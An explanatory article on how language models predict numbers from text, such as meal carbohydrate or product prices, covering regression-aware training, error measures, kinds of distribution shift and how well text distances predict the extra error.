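# How well language models predict numbers from text when the wording, language or domain changes

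## How language models predict numbers from text

Numerical prediction from text, or text regression, is the task of reading a text and predicting one number that can be compared with a true value. People use language models to estimate the price of a product, the quality of a translation or the carbohydrate in a meal. *NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) tests carbohydrate estimates with 11,857 short meal descriptions based on dietary survey records from eleven countries. One describes an evening bagel with a slice of melted American cheese, a meal that contains 56.86 grams of carbohydrate. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions, and one of the researchers checked them against the records.

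People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin at meals in proportion to the carbohydrate they are about to eat. They divide the grams of carbohydrate by a personal ratio, commonly estimated at 15 grams per unit of insulin. At that ratio, the bagel calls for about 3.8 units. If a model predicted 87 grams, the dose would be 5.8 units, and two extra units can push blood glucose below the safe range. *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* lists confusion, seizures and coma among the effects of low glucose, and eye disease among the long-term effects of high glucose.

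According to *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, an error of 10 grams of carbohydrate per meal is commonly accepted, although patients often miss by much more. Hua and colleagues set a stricter limit of 7.5 grams, which corresponds to half a unit of insulin by a common rule of thumb. The best system in their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions to reason step by step, came within that limit on 66.82% of meals. Several models also did better than three professional nutritionists who estimated 72 of the American meals without looking anything up. DTN-UK, a British diabetes technology network, accepts the use of general chatbots to help make first carbohydrate estimates from food images, but warns that they cannot safely recommend insulin doses.

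The task differs from an arithmetic problem, which contains everything needed for its answer. The bagel description contains no carbohydrate figure, so the model has to supply one from what it learned in training, and the result can be off by a little or a lot. The task also differs from classification, which sorts texts into categories with no distance between them, such as spam and legitimate mail. These distinctions are not sharp, since a meal of four foods still requires a sum and a five-star rating can be treated as either a category or a number. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025) grade such tasks by how much understanding of the text they require. Predicting a house price from floor area and number of bedrooms requires little, while predicting the sentiment of a review requires some grasp of meaning. The hardest level includes finding how far a mathematical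 solution runs before its first mistake.

### Ways of producing a number

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a digit. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses those probabilities to pick the next one. To answer 12.34, a model may write "1", "2", ".", "3" and "4", and the program then converts this string into a number. Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, call this autoregressive regression. The model needs no added components and can write out its reasoning before the answer. The output may not be a number, so researchers need a rule for that case. Lukasik and colleagues treat such output as zero, while Hua and colleagues let the model write −1 when it cannot answer and report the share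 of questions it answered.

Examples in the prompt can show a model that was not trained for the task what kind of number to give. A prompt might list two films with one viewer's scores, then a third film for the model to score. Hua and colleagues put three meals with their answers in every prompt. When they also asked for step-by-step working, the share of answers within 7.5 grams of the correct value, averaged over twelve models, rose from 43.24% to 47.46%. Individual answers can change much more. For a lunch of water, a piece of thin-crust pepperoni pizza and a cup of low-sugar chocolate milk, GPT-4o-mini gave 36 grams under the plain prompt and 54 with step-by-step working. With entries from a food database in the prompt, it gave 28.39, which is the database figure for 100 grams of the pizza alone. With both the database entries and step-by-step working, it gave 52.88.

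A regression head is a small network that predicts a number directly, so the model doesn't have to write it as text. As the model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and the head maps these hidden states to one value. Training can then reduce numerical error directly. Many heads average the hidden states over the whole text, which can obscure a decisive detail such as "half a cup". *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) introduced a head that goes over the hidden states several times and refines a summary on each pass. It beat the written-digit methods and the simpler heads on six datasets, with four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

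Adding a head does not always give better predictions than having the model write the number. In *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the peak memory use of Python programs. With a plain head, the model reached a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means it put the programs in exactly the right order. The same model reached 0.93 after training to write the number. The two methods were almost level at predicting the solubility of molecules, which the model read as short strings. The design of the head and the length of the input probably matter more than whether the model uses a head or writes digits.

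Some companies don't release a model's hidden states but sell embeddings, each a single list of numbers that summarises a text. A user can train a separate regressor on these embeddings without training the language model. *Understanding LLM Embeddings for Regression* (Tang, Yang and Song, 2024) compared embeddings with hand-made features on four families of engineering tasks at Google. Embeddings beat the hand-made features on 2.7% to 41.3% of the tasks, depending on the model and task family, and did best where the input had many settings. Larger models gave better embeddings within Google's T5 family but not reliably within its Gemini family. The inputs were lists of settings, so the results are weaker evidence about ordinary prose.

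### Why ordinary token training ignores distance

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the exact tokens of the right answer. The quantity it reduces, the loss, is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log p(correct string | text)

Suppose the target is 1, and two models each give the string "1" a probability of 0.6. The first puts the remaining 0.4 on "1.1" and the second puts it on "11". Both have a loss of 0.51, although a wrong answer would miss by 0.1 from the first model and by 10 from the second.

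Picking the most likely string is a separate source of error. For example, a description might fit two dishes, one with no carbohydrate (probability 0.51) and one with 100 grams (probability 0.49). A model that has learned these probabilities exactly still answers 0, but the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average, 49 grams. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the gap between these two answers can be as large as half the highest possible target, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

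Regression-aware methods return the average instead. They take a grid of candidate numbers and weight each candidate y by the probability that the model gives to its string:

prediction = Σ p(y | text) × y

When the target is 1, the model that gives "1.1" a probability of 0.4 now predicts 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.1 = 1.04, and the model that gives "11" a probability of 0.4 predicts 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can apply the formula after ordinary training. But Lukasik and colleagues show that small errors in the probabilities can still produce large numerical errors when the targets cover a wide range. Their regression-aware fine-tuning therefore uses the formula in the loss, which becomes (target − prediction)². The two models then have losses of 0.0016 and 16, so training corrects the second far more strongly. The grid can be coarse, because weights of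 0.4 on 0 and 0.6 on 100 give a prediction of 60.

Scoring every candidate on the grid takes extra computation. Park and colleagues add that someone has to fix the grid in advance, which is awkward when the range of targets varies from task to task. Plain token training can also work. In *Simulating large systems with Regression Language Models*, Akhauri and Song (2025) used it to train a model with only 60 million parameters to forecast the efficiency of Google's computing clusters, and the predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly. Su and Lease accept that large-scale training can make up for the mismatch, but point out that it relies on massive proprietary datasets, which makes it impractical for most applications.

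### Measuring the error

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between predicted and true numbers, in the units of the task. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) squares each distance, averages the squares and takes the root, so that one large miss weighs more than several small ones. Rank correlation, usually in Spearman's version, compares the order of the predictions with the order of the true values and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Three invented models and three invented meals show how the measures can disagree:

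| | True carbohydrate (g) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal 1 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Meal 2 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Meal 3 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| MAE | | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| RMSE | | 10 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

Models A and B have the same mean absolute error (MAE). A's predictions are always 10 grams too high, so a user could correct them by subtracting 10. Relying on B would leave a person two units of insulin short after the third meal. Model C predicts the same number for every input, yet its root mean squared error (RMSE) is lower than B's.

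Tchuindjo and Khattab trained NeoBERT, a small text-reading network, to find the first mistake in mathematical solutions, and it learned to answer close to the average every time. Its squared error was 1.01 times that of always guessing the mean, which was better than the 1.13 of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a detailed prompt. But NeoBERT scored only 0.06 on a concordance measure that rewards correct ordering as well as closeness (1 is perfect), while GPT-4.1 scored 0.52. The newer GPT-5 beat both models on both measures, with a relative squared error of 0.78 and a concordance of 0.69.

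A model with a low average error can still tend to overestimate some inputs and underestimate others. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* reports a low overall mean absolute error, but the estimates were too low for carbohydrate-rich meals, which leads to too little insulin, and too high for small meals, which raises the risk of low blood glucose.

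### Fine-tuning by example and by reward

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, usually with the cross-entropy loss. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train two open models, the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3, on 26,549 meal descriptions. Each example answer named the foods, gave the carbohydrate in each and added up the amounts.

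In reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a formula turns each answer into a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The formula scores the finished number, so the reward can depend on how far that number is from the true value. Dhaliwal and colleagues had the model write eight answers for each meal and compared several rewards. The crudest gives 1 for an estimate within 7.5 grams of the true value and 0 otherwise. A linear reward is the negative of the error. A bell-shaped reward falls smoothly as the error grows, to about three quarters of its maximum at 7.5 grams and about 1% at 30 grams.

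Their RL method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the critic, alongside the model. The critic predicts the reward an answer will get, and each training step depends on how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction. When the reward is based on error, the critic is in effect predicting the error. An error of 12 grams on a meal then counts as a success if the critic predicted 30 grams, and as a failure if it predicted 3. The critic's prediction can therefore also serve as a confidence signal.

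A language model picks tokens partly at random, so repeating a question produces a distribution of written answers. Park and colleagues draw 32 answers per input and average them. If the true value is 5 and three attempts give 3, 4 and 8, the average is correct even though no single attempt is. Akhauri and Song found that wider distributions went with larger errors on their cluster data.

The variation persists even at the lowest randomness settings. Diabettech's *I asked AI to count my carbs 27000 times* reports a test that sent 13 food photographs more than 500 times each to each of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the blogger, the carbohydrate estimates for a single photograph varied enough to cause a hypoglycaemic emergency. It is unclear how far this applies to written descriptions.

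### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Data are in-distribution for a model when they come from the same source as the data used to fit or tune it. They are out-of-distribution, or "shifted", when they come from a source that differs in some stated way, whether in wording, subject matter or a text's true number.

A test score is an average over one collection of inputs. Training lowers the error by using whatever regularities the examples contain, and some hold only within that collection. For example, the words "genuine manufacturer part" may go with a higher price among refrigerator parts but help little in pricing headphones. Dhaliwal and colleagues tuned models on Amazon's appliance listings and then tested them on electronics. The MAE of the 4-billion-parameter SFT model rose from 12.48 dollars on appliances to 17.56 dollars on electronics. For meals, it rose from 10.23 grams on English descriptions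 to 30.02 grams on descriptions in five other languages. Even the English test was only roughly in-distribution, since the training meals came from a US food database and the test meals from dietary surveys.

Much of the rise in error in the meal task would have happened without any tuning. The untuned model's error rose from 18.07 to 32.47 grams, so the second set of meals was harder to begin with. The improvement from tuning shrank from 7.84 grams to 2.45. In the price task, it grew from 6.29 dollars on appliances to 11.57 on electronics. A user could not have predicted from a score on familiar data whether the improvement would shrink or grow. These are small models, and none of the studies above tested the strongest systems of late 2026.

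## What counts as a change of wording, language or domain

Statisticians describe a collection of texts and their true numbers as a probability distribution, p(x, y), where x is a text and y is its number. It splits into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y given x)

Here p(x) is how often each text occurs, and p(y given x) is the distribution of true numbers among the cases that share a text. For example, "a plate of pasta" describes many meals with different amounts of carbohydrate. Together, p(x) and p(y given x) determine p(y), how often each number occurs.

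A shift is any difference in p(x, y) between two collections. This definition is very broad. As *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out, it even covers a second task in which every right answer is reversed. Researchers therefore sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| p(x) | p(y given x) | covariate shift |
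| p(y) | p(x given y) | prior probability shift, target shift, label shift |
| p(y given x) | p(x) | concept shift, label shift |
| p(x) and p(y given x) | neither | full shift |

"Label shift" appears twice because papers define it differently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* uses it for a change in p(y), while *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language models on new data, uses it for a change in p(y given x). Some writers have used "concept shift" for every kind of dataset shift, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021).

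The categories also overlap. Suppose that small meals contain 30 grams of carbohydrate and large ones 90, and that people say "a plate of pasta" equally often for both. If 80% of meals are small, the average for that phrase is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 grams. If half are small, it is 60 grams. The estimate for the phrase should therefore change, even though people describe each size of meal as before. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes more generally that a change in p(y) can alter p(y given x). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) discusses changes that fit the definitions of both covariate shift and prior probability shift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

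Choosing between covariate shift and a shift in p(y) requires knowing how the data arose. Covariate shift is a natural assumption when x causes y, while a shift in p(y) is more natural when y causes x, as when an illness causes symptoms. Meal descriptions fit neither pattern well, because the meal determines both the description and the amount of carbohydrate.

### Linguistic, domain and relation shift

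A linguistic shift changes the wording, format, style, dialect or language of the input without changing the true number. It changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the distribution of true numbers, p(y), as when someone rewords every description in a test set.

A domain shift is a change in what the inputs are about, such as from kitchen appliances to electronics. It changes the distribution of inputs, p(x), and usually the distribution of target values, p(y), as well. For example, electronics have a different range of prices from kitchen appliances.

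In a relation shift, the same text has a different true number, so p(y given x) changes. In Mexico a tortilla is a flatbread, while in Spain it is usually an omelette, often with potato. "100 grams of tortilla" therefore means much less carbohydrate in Spain.

Many researchers use "domain" more loosely. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* notes that the word has no precise definition and applies it to texts that differ in topic or style. *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models* (Štefánik, 2022) uses it interchangeably with "distribution". By either usage, switching from formal to casual meal descriptions could count as a domain shift. The narrower definition is more useful for numerical prediction because it separates changes that affect only style, which leave the correct answers the same, from changes such as a new type of product, which may require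 new knowledge.

Real data often mix these shifts. A new domain can also change what a phrase implies. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Dhaliwal and colleagues call their test in five languages a linguistic shift, but its meals came from different dietary records than those in their English test. The 4-billion-parameter SFT model's error was about 20 grams higher on the five-language test than on the English one. When they compared English and non-English descriptions of the same meals, its error differed by only 7.27 grams, so most of the rise probably came from the different meals and records rather than the language.

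### Adversarial inputs and inputs outside the task

An adversarial input is a text that someone has altered to make a model fail. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that swap letters, replace words with synonyms or paraphrase whole sentences. Some attacks use the model's probabilities to find the words that matter most to its answer. A hurried user might make the same typo as an attacker, but the attacker searches for edits that make the model fail. Error on adversarial inputs is therefore closer to a worst case, while error under a linguistic shift is an average over the way some group of people writes. Li and colleagues treat both as changes in p(x), the distribution of inputs. They warn that adversarial text can be too rare or unnatural to represent realistic use, and that some attacks change the right answer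 by accident.

Some robustness tests fall between these categories. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether an item's price lay between two bounds. When they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, accuracy fell from 96% to 91%. But they selected alterations because they caused a notable drop, so the result probably overstates the effect of a typical irrelevant change.

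Other inputs don't belong to the task. Dhaliwal and colleagues asked their carbohydrate models for a limerick about a fan of the Zelda video games. The 4-billion-parameter SFT model answered that the limerick has 23.53 grams of carbohydrate. Such a request is out-of-distribution, but it has no true carbohydrate value, so there is no error in grams to measure. The model should write the limerick, or at least decline to give a number.

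### The same-number test

A change is purely linguistic if an informed person would give the same number for both versions. This person knows the subject and both languages but sees only the text, not the record behind it. Someone who could see the record would give the same number for any two descriptions of it, even if one description of a meal left out half the food. If the text leaves the number uncertain, the range of plausible numbers should also stay the same.

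The same-number test compares pairs of texts because p(y given x) is sometimes undefined. If all the tuning data are in English, they include no numbers for Spanish text, so saying that the relation "stayed the same" for Spanish descriptions has no definite meaning. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this problem undermines earlier definitions of relation shift. They instead match new inputs mainly to nearby inputs in the old data and compare the numbers that go with each. The same-number test does something similar, but a person chooses the pairs, such as an English and a Spanish description of one meal.

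A translation can fail the test by making readers think of a different dish. If a translator leaves a Spaniard's "tortilla" as "tortilla" in English, many readers will picture a flatbread and overestimate the carbohydrate. The English word is now paired with an omelette's carbohydrate content, so p(y given x) has changed. "Potato omelette" would pass because it changes only p(x). To reduce such problems, Dhaliwal and colleagues took the English and local-language versions from the dietary records instead of relying on automatic translation.

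Replacing "a cup" with "240 g" swaps a volume for a weight. A cup of milk weighs about 240 g, so for milk the replacement changes little besides p(x). A cup of cornflakes weighs far less, so if someone makes the same replacement and keeps the old answer, "240 g of cornflakes" is labelled with the carbohydrate content of a much smaller portion, which changes p(y given x). The size of a cup also varies, from about 240 millilitres in the United States to 200 in Japan. This can cause a relation shift for "a cup of rice", because the correct answer can change while the text stays the same.

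Replacing the currency symbol changes the right answer to some questions but not others. The answers to Huang and colleagues' questions depend on the order of the amounts, which is the same in any currency, so only p(x) changes. In price prediction, the right answer does change. One of the Amazon listings is a refrigerator door bin at 79.16 dollars, and 79.16 would be wrong in lira. If the prompt names the new currency, p(x) and p(y) change together. If the prompt doesn't mention a currency and the true prices are now in lira, the same text is paired with different numbers, so p(y given x) has changed.

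Language models can also read rows of a table as text. Suppose a row contains "X0: 52,000" and the task is to estimate a household's rent. Renaming the column "income" leaves the data unchanged, but a reader would then know what the figure means and would probably give a different estimate. The two versions therefore fail the test, although formally only p(x) has shifted, towards texts that carry more information. But someone who had already studied hundreds of rows might have worked out what X0 stood for, and would then give the same estimate for both. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide beforehand which examples the informed person has seen.

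Casual descriptions often leave out details. For each meal in their multilingual data, Dhaliwal and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write three versions of the description, with at least one omitting the exact grams and at least one summarising the meal. One Spanish description mentions about 70 grams of sweet bread, which contains 39.47 grams of carbohydrate. Without the weight, a reader who assumes a 50-gram piece would answer 28 grams, and one who assumes 100 grams would answer 56. Omitting the weight therefore fails the test, even though the recorded number is the same. Here p(x) has moved towards vaguer texts, and no reader could avoid all of the extra error.

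### Whether a robust model should ignore wording

Researchers often take it for granted that a good model gives the same answer however the writer phrases the input. The argument has three premises:

1. The true number depends on what the text describes, and not on how the writer expresses it.
2. Rewording leaves what the text describes unchanged.
3. A model that has learned the task bases its prediction on whatever determines the true number.

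Rewording should therefore not change the prediction. For the first premise, Li and colleagues distinguish semantic features, which carry information about the right answer, from background features such as syntax and writing style, which do not. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes artificial datasets built on a similar split between "invariant" and "spurious" parts of the input. Huang and colleagues assume a version of the third premise, that a model with a systematic solution should stay correct despite irrelevant changes.

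The second premise can fail after a tiny edit. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John", in which the speaker thanks four people. Without the first comma, Anna is the mother's name and the speaker thanks three. A person can catch such cases by comparing each original sentence with its edited version.

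The objection to the first premise is more serious, because wording is often evidence about y. Li and colleagues' definition requires a background feature to be equally common whatever the right answer is. Real wording rarely meets that condition. A Spanish speaker who writes "jugo de naranja" for orange juice is probably from Latin America, since most people in Spain would write "zumo". The choice of word is therefore evidence about likely recipes and portion sizes, and a model should use it, as an informed person would.

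A link between writing style and price may hold on one website and fail on the next, so there is good reason to ignore clues that hold in only one collection of texts. The case for ignoring dialect is weaker, because dialect remains a clue to local food wherever people from that region describe their meals.

When a text states every ingredient and weight, dialect adds no information, so a model should give the same number for every phrasing. When the text leaves something out, dialect can help a model infer what is missing, and a model that ignores it may be less accurate.

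Stability alone is not enough, since a model that always answers 40 grams is perfectly stable. Li and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to resist adversarial edits can keep their old answer even when an edit has changed the correct one. A model that estimates carbohydrates should give the same answer for "half a cup" and "1/2 cup", but a different one for "a cup".

### What a pretrained model has already seen

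A shift is relative to earlier data, and for a large language model it is not obvious which data to use. These models first learn from a large part of the public web (pretraining), then from example instructions and feedback, and sometimes from data for a particular task. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each stage. For example, a coding request in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the instruction data. If the model fails on such a request, the cause is poor instruction-following rather than missing knowledge.

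Outsiders can often inspect only part of a model's pretraining data, or none of it, especially if the model is proprietary. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ, sometimes because the researchers can't access the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and text, argues that training on such broad data makes the boundary between data inside and outside the training distribution ill-defined.

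Researchers can guarantee that an input is new to a model if they control all its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typos. It then put one typo in each word of a chosen share of the words. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the text split into tokens. Repeating this with a model the size of a commercial system would be extremely expensive.

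The sources for numerical prediction are mostly public, so Qwen-3's pretraining data may have included both the food database and the Amazon listings. Dhaliwal and colleagues call the electronics products "unseen", but they can only confirm that the products were absent from the fine-tuning data. A low error on electronics might partly reflect prices memorized in pretraining.

Researchers also disagree about which shifts matter for such models. *Contextures* (2025) argues that it is enough to study sub-population shift, in which the same groups occur in different proportions. This is plausible if the pretraining data included some examples of every group. But Wang and colleagues point to facts that appeared after pretraining. A change in proportions does not account for such facts, for example the price of a product released last week.

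Yang and colleagues define "out-of-distribution" partly by performance, applying the term when a model does significantly worse on the new data. This avoids the question of what the model has seen, but we can't use the definition to test whether a shift causes errors, because the errors are part of the definition. A harder test also counts as a shift under this definition, even if its texts come from the same source.

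The most practical reference is data that researchers can inspect. For a fine-tuned model, this is usually the fine-tuning data. For a confidence signal, it is the calibration data, meaning the examples used to adjust the signal. For a model used only through prompts, it can be the test set on which its error was measured. By comparing new data with any of these, researchers can check whether an earlier score still holds, but they cannot establish that the model was never trained on similar data.

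## Measuring a shift and the error it causes

The size of a shift in the data does not determine how much worse the predictions get. Translating a meal description into Amharic changes every word, but may add little error if the model handles Amharic well. "Tortilla" means different foods in different countries, so an estimate can be far off even when the text is identical.

Anyone with the two sets of texts can measure the distance between them. Measuring the extra error also requires true numbers for the new data, which are often expensive to collect. A distance that reliably predicted the extra error would let researchers estimate it without those numbers.

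### Distance between two collections of text

Vocabulary overlap is the percentage of distinct words in the new collection that also occur in the old one. *To Share or not to Share* (2021) notes that this measure is asymmetric, because a large collection can contain every word of a small one but not the reverse. Researchers often count only common words. *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (2020) compared the 10,000 most frequent words of each dataset and found an overlap of 36.6% between news and legal texts, which was unusually high among its domains.

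Overlap ignores how often each word occurs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes frequency into account:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P(w) is the frequency of word w in one collection and Q(w) its frequency in the other. If "grams" makes up 4% of the words in P and 1% in Q, it contributes 0.04 × log 4, or about 0.055. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that compares each collection with the average of the two. Measures based on single words miss word order and meaning, so they treat "zumo" and "jugo", both Spanish for juice, as unrelated.

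Perplexity measures how well a language model trained on the old texts predicts each token of the new ones, so it takes word order into account. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because this is an average, a few unfamiliar food names among many ordinary words can have little effect on it. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts the results of fine-tuning before it starts, therefore adds a KL divergence to detect rare terminology that perplexity may obscure. Low perplexity also doesn't show that a model can predict the number accurately. A model may easily predict the words "I had a bowl of soup" and still misestimate how much carbohydrate the soup contains.

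Embedding distance measures how much two collections of texts differ in meaning. A common method averages the embeddings in each collection and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, which is 1 when they point the same way. This method can match synonyms, and also translations if the embedding model is multilingual. But averaging hides variety, so a mixture of snacks and banquets might have a similar average to a collection of ordinary dinners. The embeddings of "50 g of rice" and "500 g of rice" may also be close, although the second has ten times the carbohydrate.

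Researchers can also train a classifier to tell which collection a text came from. If its error rate on unseen texts is e, the proxy A-distance between the collections is 2 × (1 − 2e). This distance is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when it makes no mistakes. The classifier can use any difference between the collections, including a full stop that ends every text in only one of them. The distance between English and Spanish descriptions would be close to 2 whether or not the prediction model works well on Spanish.

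### How well distance predicts error

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested 12 distance measures on 130 pairs of domains. They trained a small language model on one domain, tested it on another, and correlated the fall in its score with the distance between the two. Four of the measures gave these correlations:

| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Finding names | Sentiment |
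|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Domain classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The values for overlap are negative because overlap measures similarity. Simple word counts did about as well as the classifier, while cosine distance was almost useless. Even the correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the drops unexplained.

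Later results are less encouraging. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) tested seven language tasks in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. For fine-tuned models, the correlation between Jensen–Shannon divergence and the fall in score was 0.43 for sentiment, 0.02 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and −0.02 for question answering. For models given only a few examples in the prompt, it was between −0.04 and 0.20 on every task.

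Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, got the best results from Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. Jensen–Shannon did worst of their four measures, perhaps because they computed it from word embeddings instead of word frequencies. They compared samples of only 20 texts and calculated each correlation across just three test sets, so their results are weak evidence for any ranking of the measures.

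A more basic limit is that no measure that compares only the texts can detect a relation shift. One of their results probably involves such a shift. A model trained on IMDb film reviews classified 87% of Yelp reviews correctly as positive or negative, but only 17% of the sentences in SST2, another film review dataset. Guessing would give about 50%, and reversing every answer would give 83%, so the two film datasets probably use opposite codes for "positive" and "negative".

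A large distance can also be harmless. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a model on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, even though IMDb's embedding similarity to Amazon was only 37 out of 100. The model scored only 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of sentences that people wrote to fool a model, although its similarity to Amazon was higher, at 57. DynaSent has three possible answers and IMDb has two, which explains part of the difference in scores, but not most of it.

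These tests all use classification or text generation, so it is unclear how well any distance predicts MAE. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) adds that an estimate can correlate with accuracy overall without reliably showing which model or dataset will do better. Distance is most useful for choosing which new data to check first, but it can't replace a sample with known answers.

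### Gaps, percentages and guessing

When the true numbers are known for both collections, the simplest measure is the absolute gap, which is the new MAE minus the old. The percentage change divides this gap by the old MAE. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model's error rises from 5 to 8 grams and another's from 20 to 26, the first has the smaller gap (3 grams against 6) but the larger percentage change (60% against 30%), even though it is more accurate on both collections. Percentage change penalises models that start out accurate because it divides by the old MAE, which is small for those models.

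Neither measure shows whether a rise in MAE comes from the model or from the numbers it has to predict. Errors can be much larger when prices range from 10 to 500 dollars than when they range from 10 to 20. As part of routine data cleaning, Dhaliwal and colleagues removed appliances priced above the 90th percentile, which narrows the range of prices and would lower the error of almost any method.

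One remedy is to compare the model with someone who gives the same answer for every input. The best constant guess under MAE is the median of the true numbers, so the comparison is:

improvement over guessing = 1 − (model's MAE / MAE of the median guess)

In an invented example, always guessing the median gives an MAE of 20 in domain A and 30 in domain B, while a model has an MAE of 12 in A and 17 in B. The model's error is 42% higher in B. Relative to the spread of the true numbers, though, it does slightly better there, because its error is 43% lower than that of guessing the median, compared with 40% lower in A.

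Each domain needs its own median, because using A's median in B would usually make guessing look worse than it is and the model look better. The baseline also measures only how spread out the numbers are, not how much information the texts give about them. If the numbers are grams of carbohydrate used to dose insulin, a patient still faces the larger error. At 15 grams per unit of insulin, the average dosing error rises from 0.8 to 1.1 units.

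Correlation has the opposite problem: it can fall when the model's errors stay the same. In another invented example, a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 grams and have nothing to do with the true value. The true values also follow a bell curve. Only their spread changes:

| Standard deviation of true values (g) | Model's MAE (g) | MAE of median guess (g) | Improvement over guessing | Correlation |
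|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 50% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 0% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | −100% | 0.45 |

The correlation here is Pearson's, which measures how closely predictions and true values follow a straight line. It equals s / √(s² + 10²), where s is the standard deviation of the true values. A researcher who saw only the correlations might conclude that the model had stopped working in the narrower domain, and one who saw only the MAE might miss that guessing the median had become more accurate than using the model. A report on a shift should therefore give the MAE, the error of the median guess and the spread of the true values in each domain.

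### Source drop and target drop

Some domains are harder even for a model trained on them. Calderon and colleagues separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift by using two reference points. The source drop is the model's score on its own domain minus its score on the new one. The target drop is the score of a model trained on the new domain minus the score of the transferred model, with both tested on the new domain. (For MAE, the subtractions are reversed, because lower is better.)

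In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C:

| Shift | Score on A | Score after the shift | Score of a model trained on the new domain | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The source drop is 15 in both cases. But training on B's own data would gain only 5 points, and training on C's would lose 5. The disagreement follows from a simple identity:

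source drop = target drop + (score on the old domain − score of a model trained on the new domain)

The part in brackets is the difference in difficulty, which is 10 points for B and 20 for C.

Calderon and colleagues measured the source drop and the target drop in more than 14,000 shifts with 21 models. For fine-tuned models, differences in domain difficulty explained at least 75% of the variation in source drops on five of the seven tasks, so a large source drop often reflects a harder domain rather than a fragile model. Many models also did better on an easier new domain but still fell short of a model trained on that domain. Word-frequency distance predicted the target drop better than the source drop. For sentiment, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.43, respectively.

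Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled data to train a second model, and a user with those data would often just use that model. For a prompted model, the nearest equivalent is to replace the examples in the prompt with examples from the new domain. Calderon and colleagues did this and found smaller average drops than for fine-tuned models, probably because a few examples adapt a model less to the old domain than fine-tuning does. Their tasks did not include numerical prediction, but the identity holds for any error measure.

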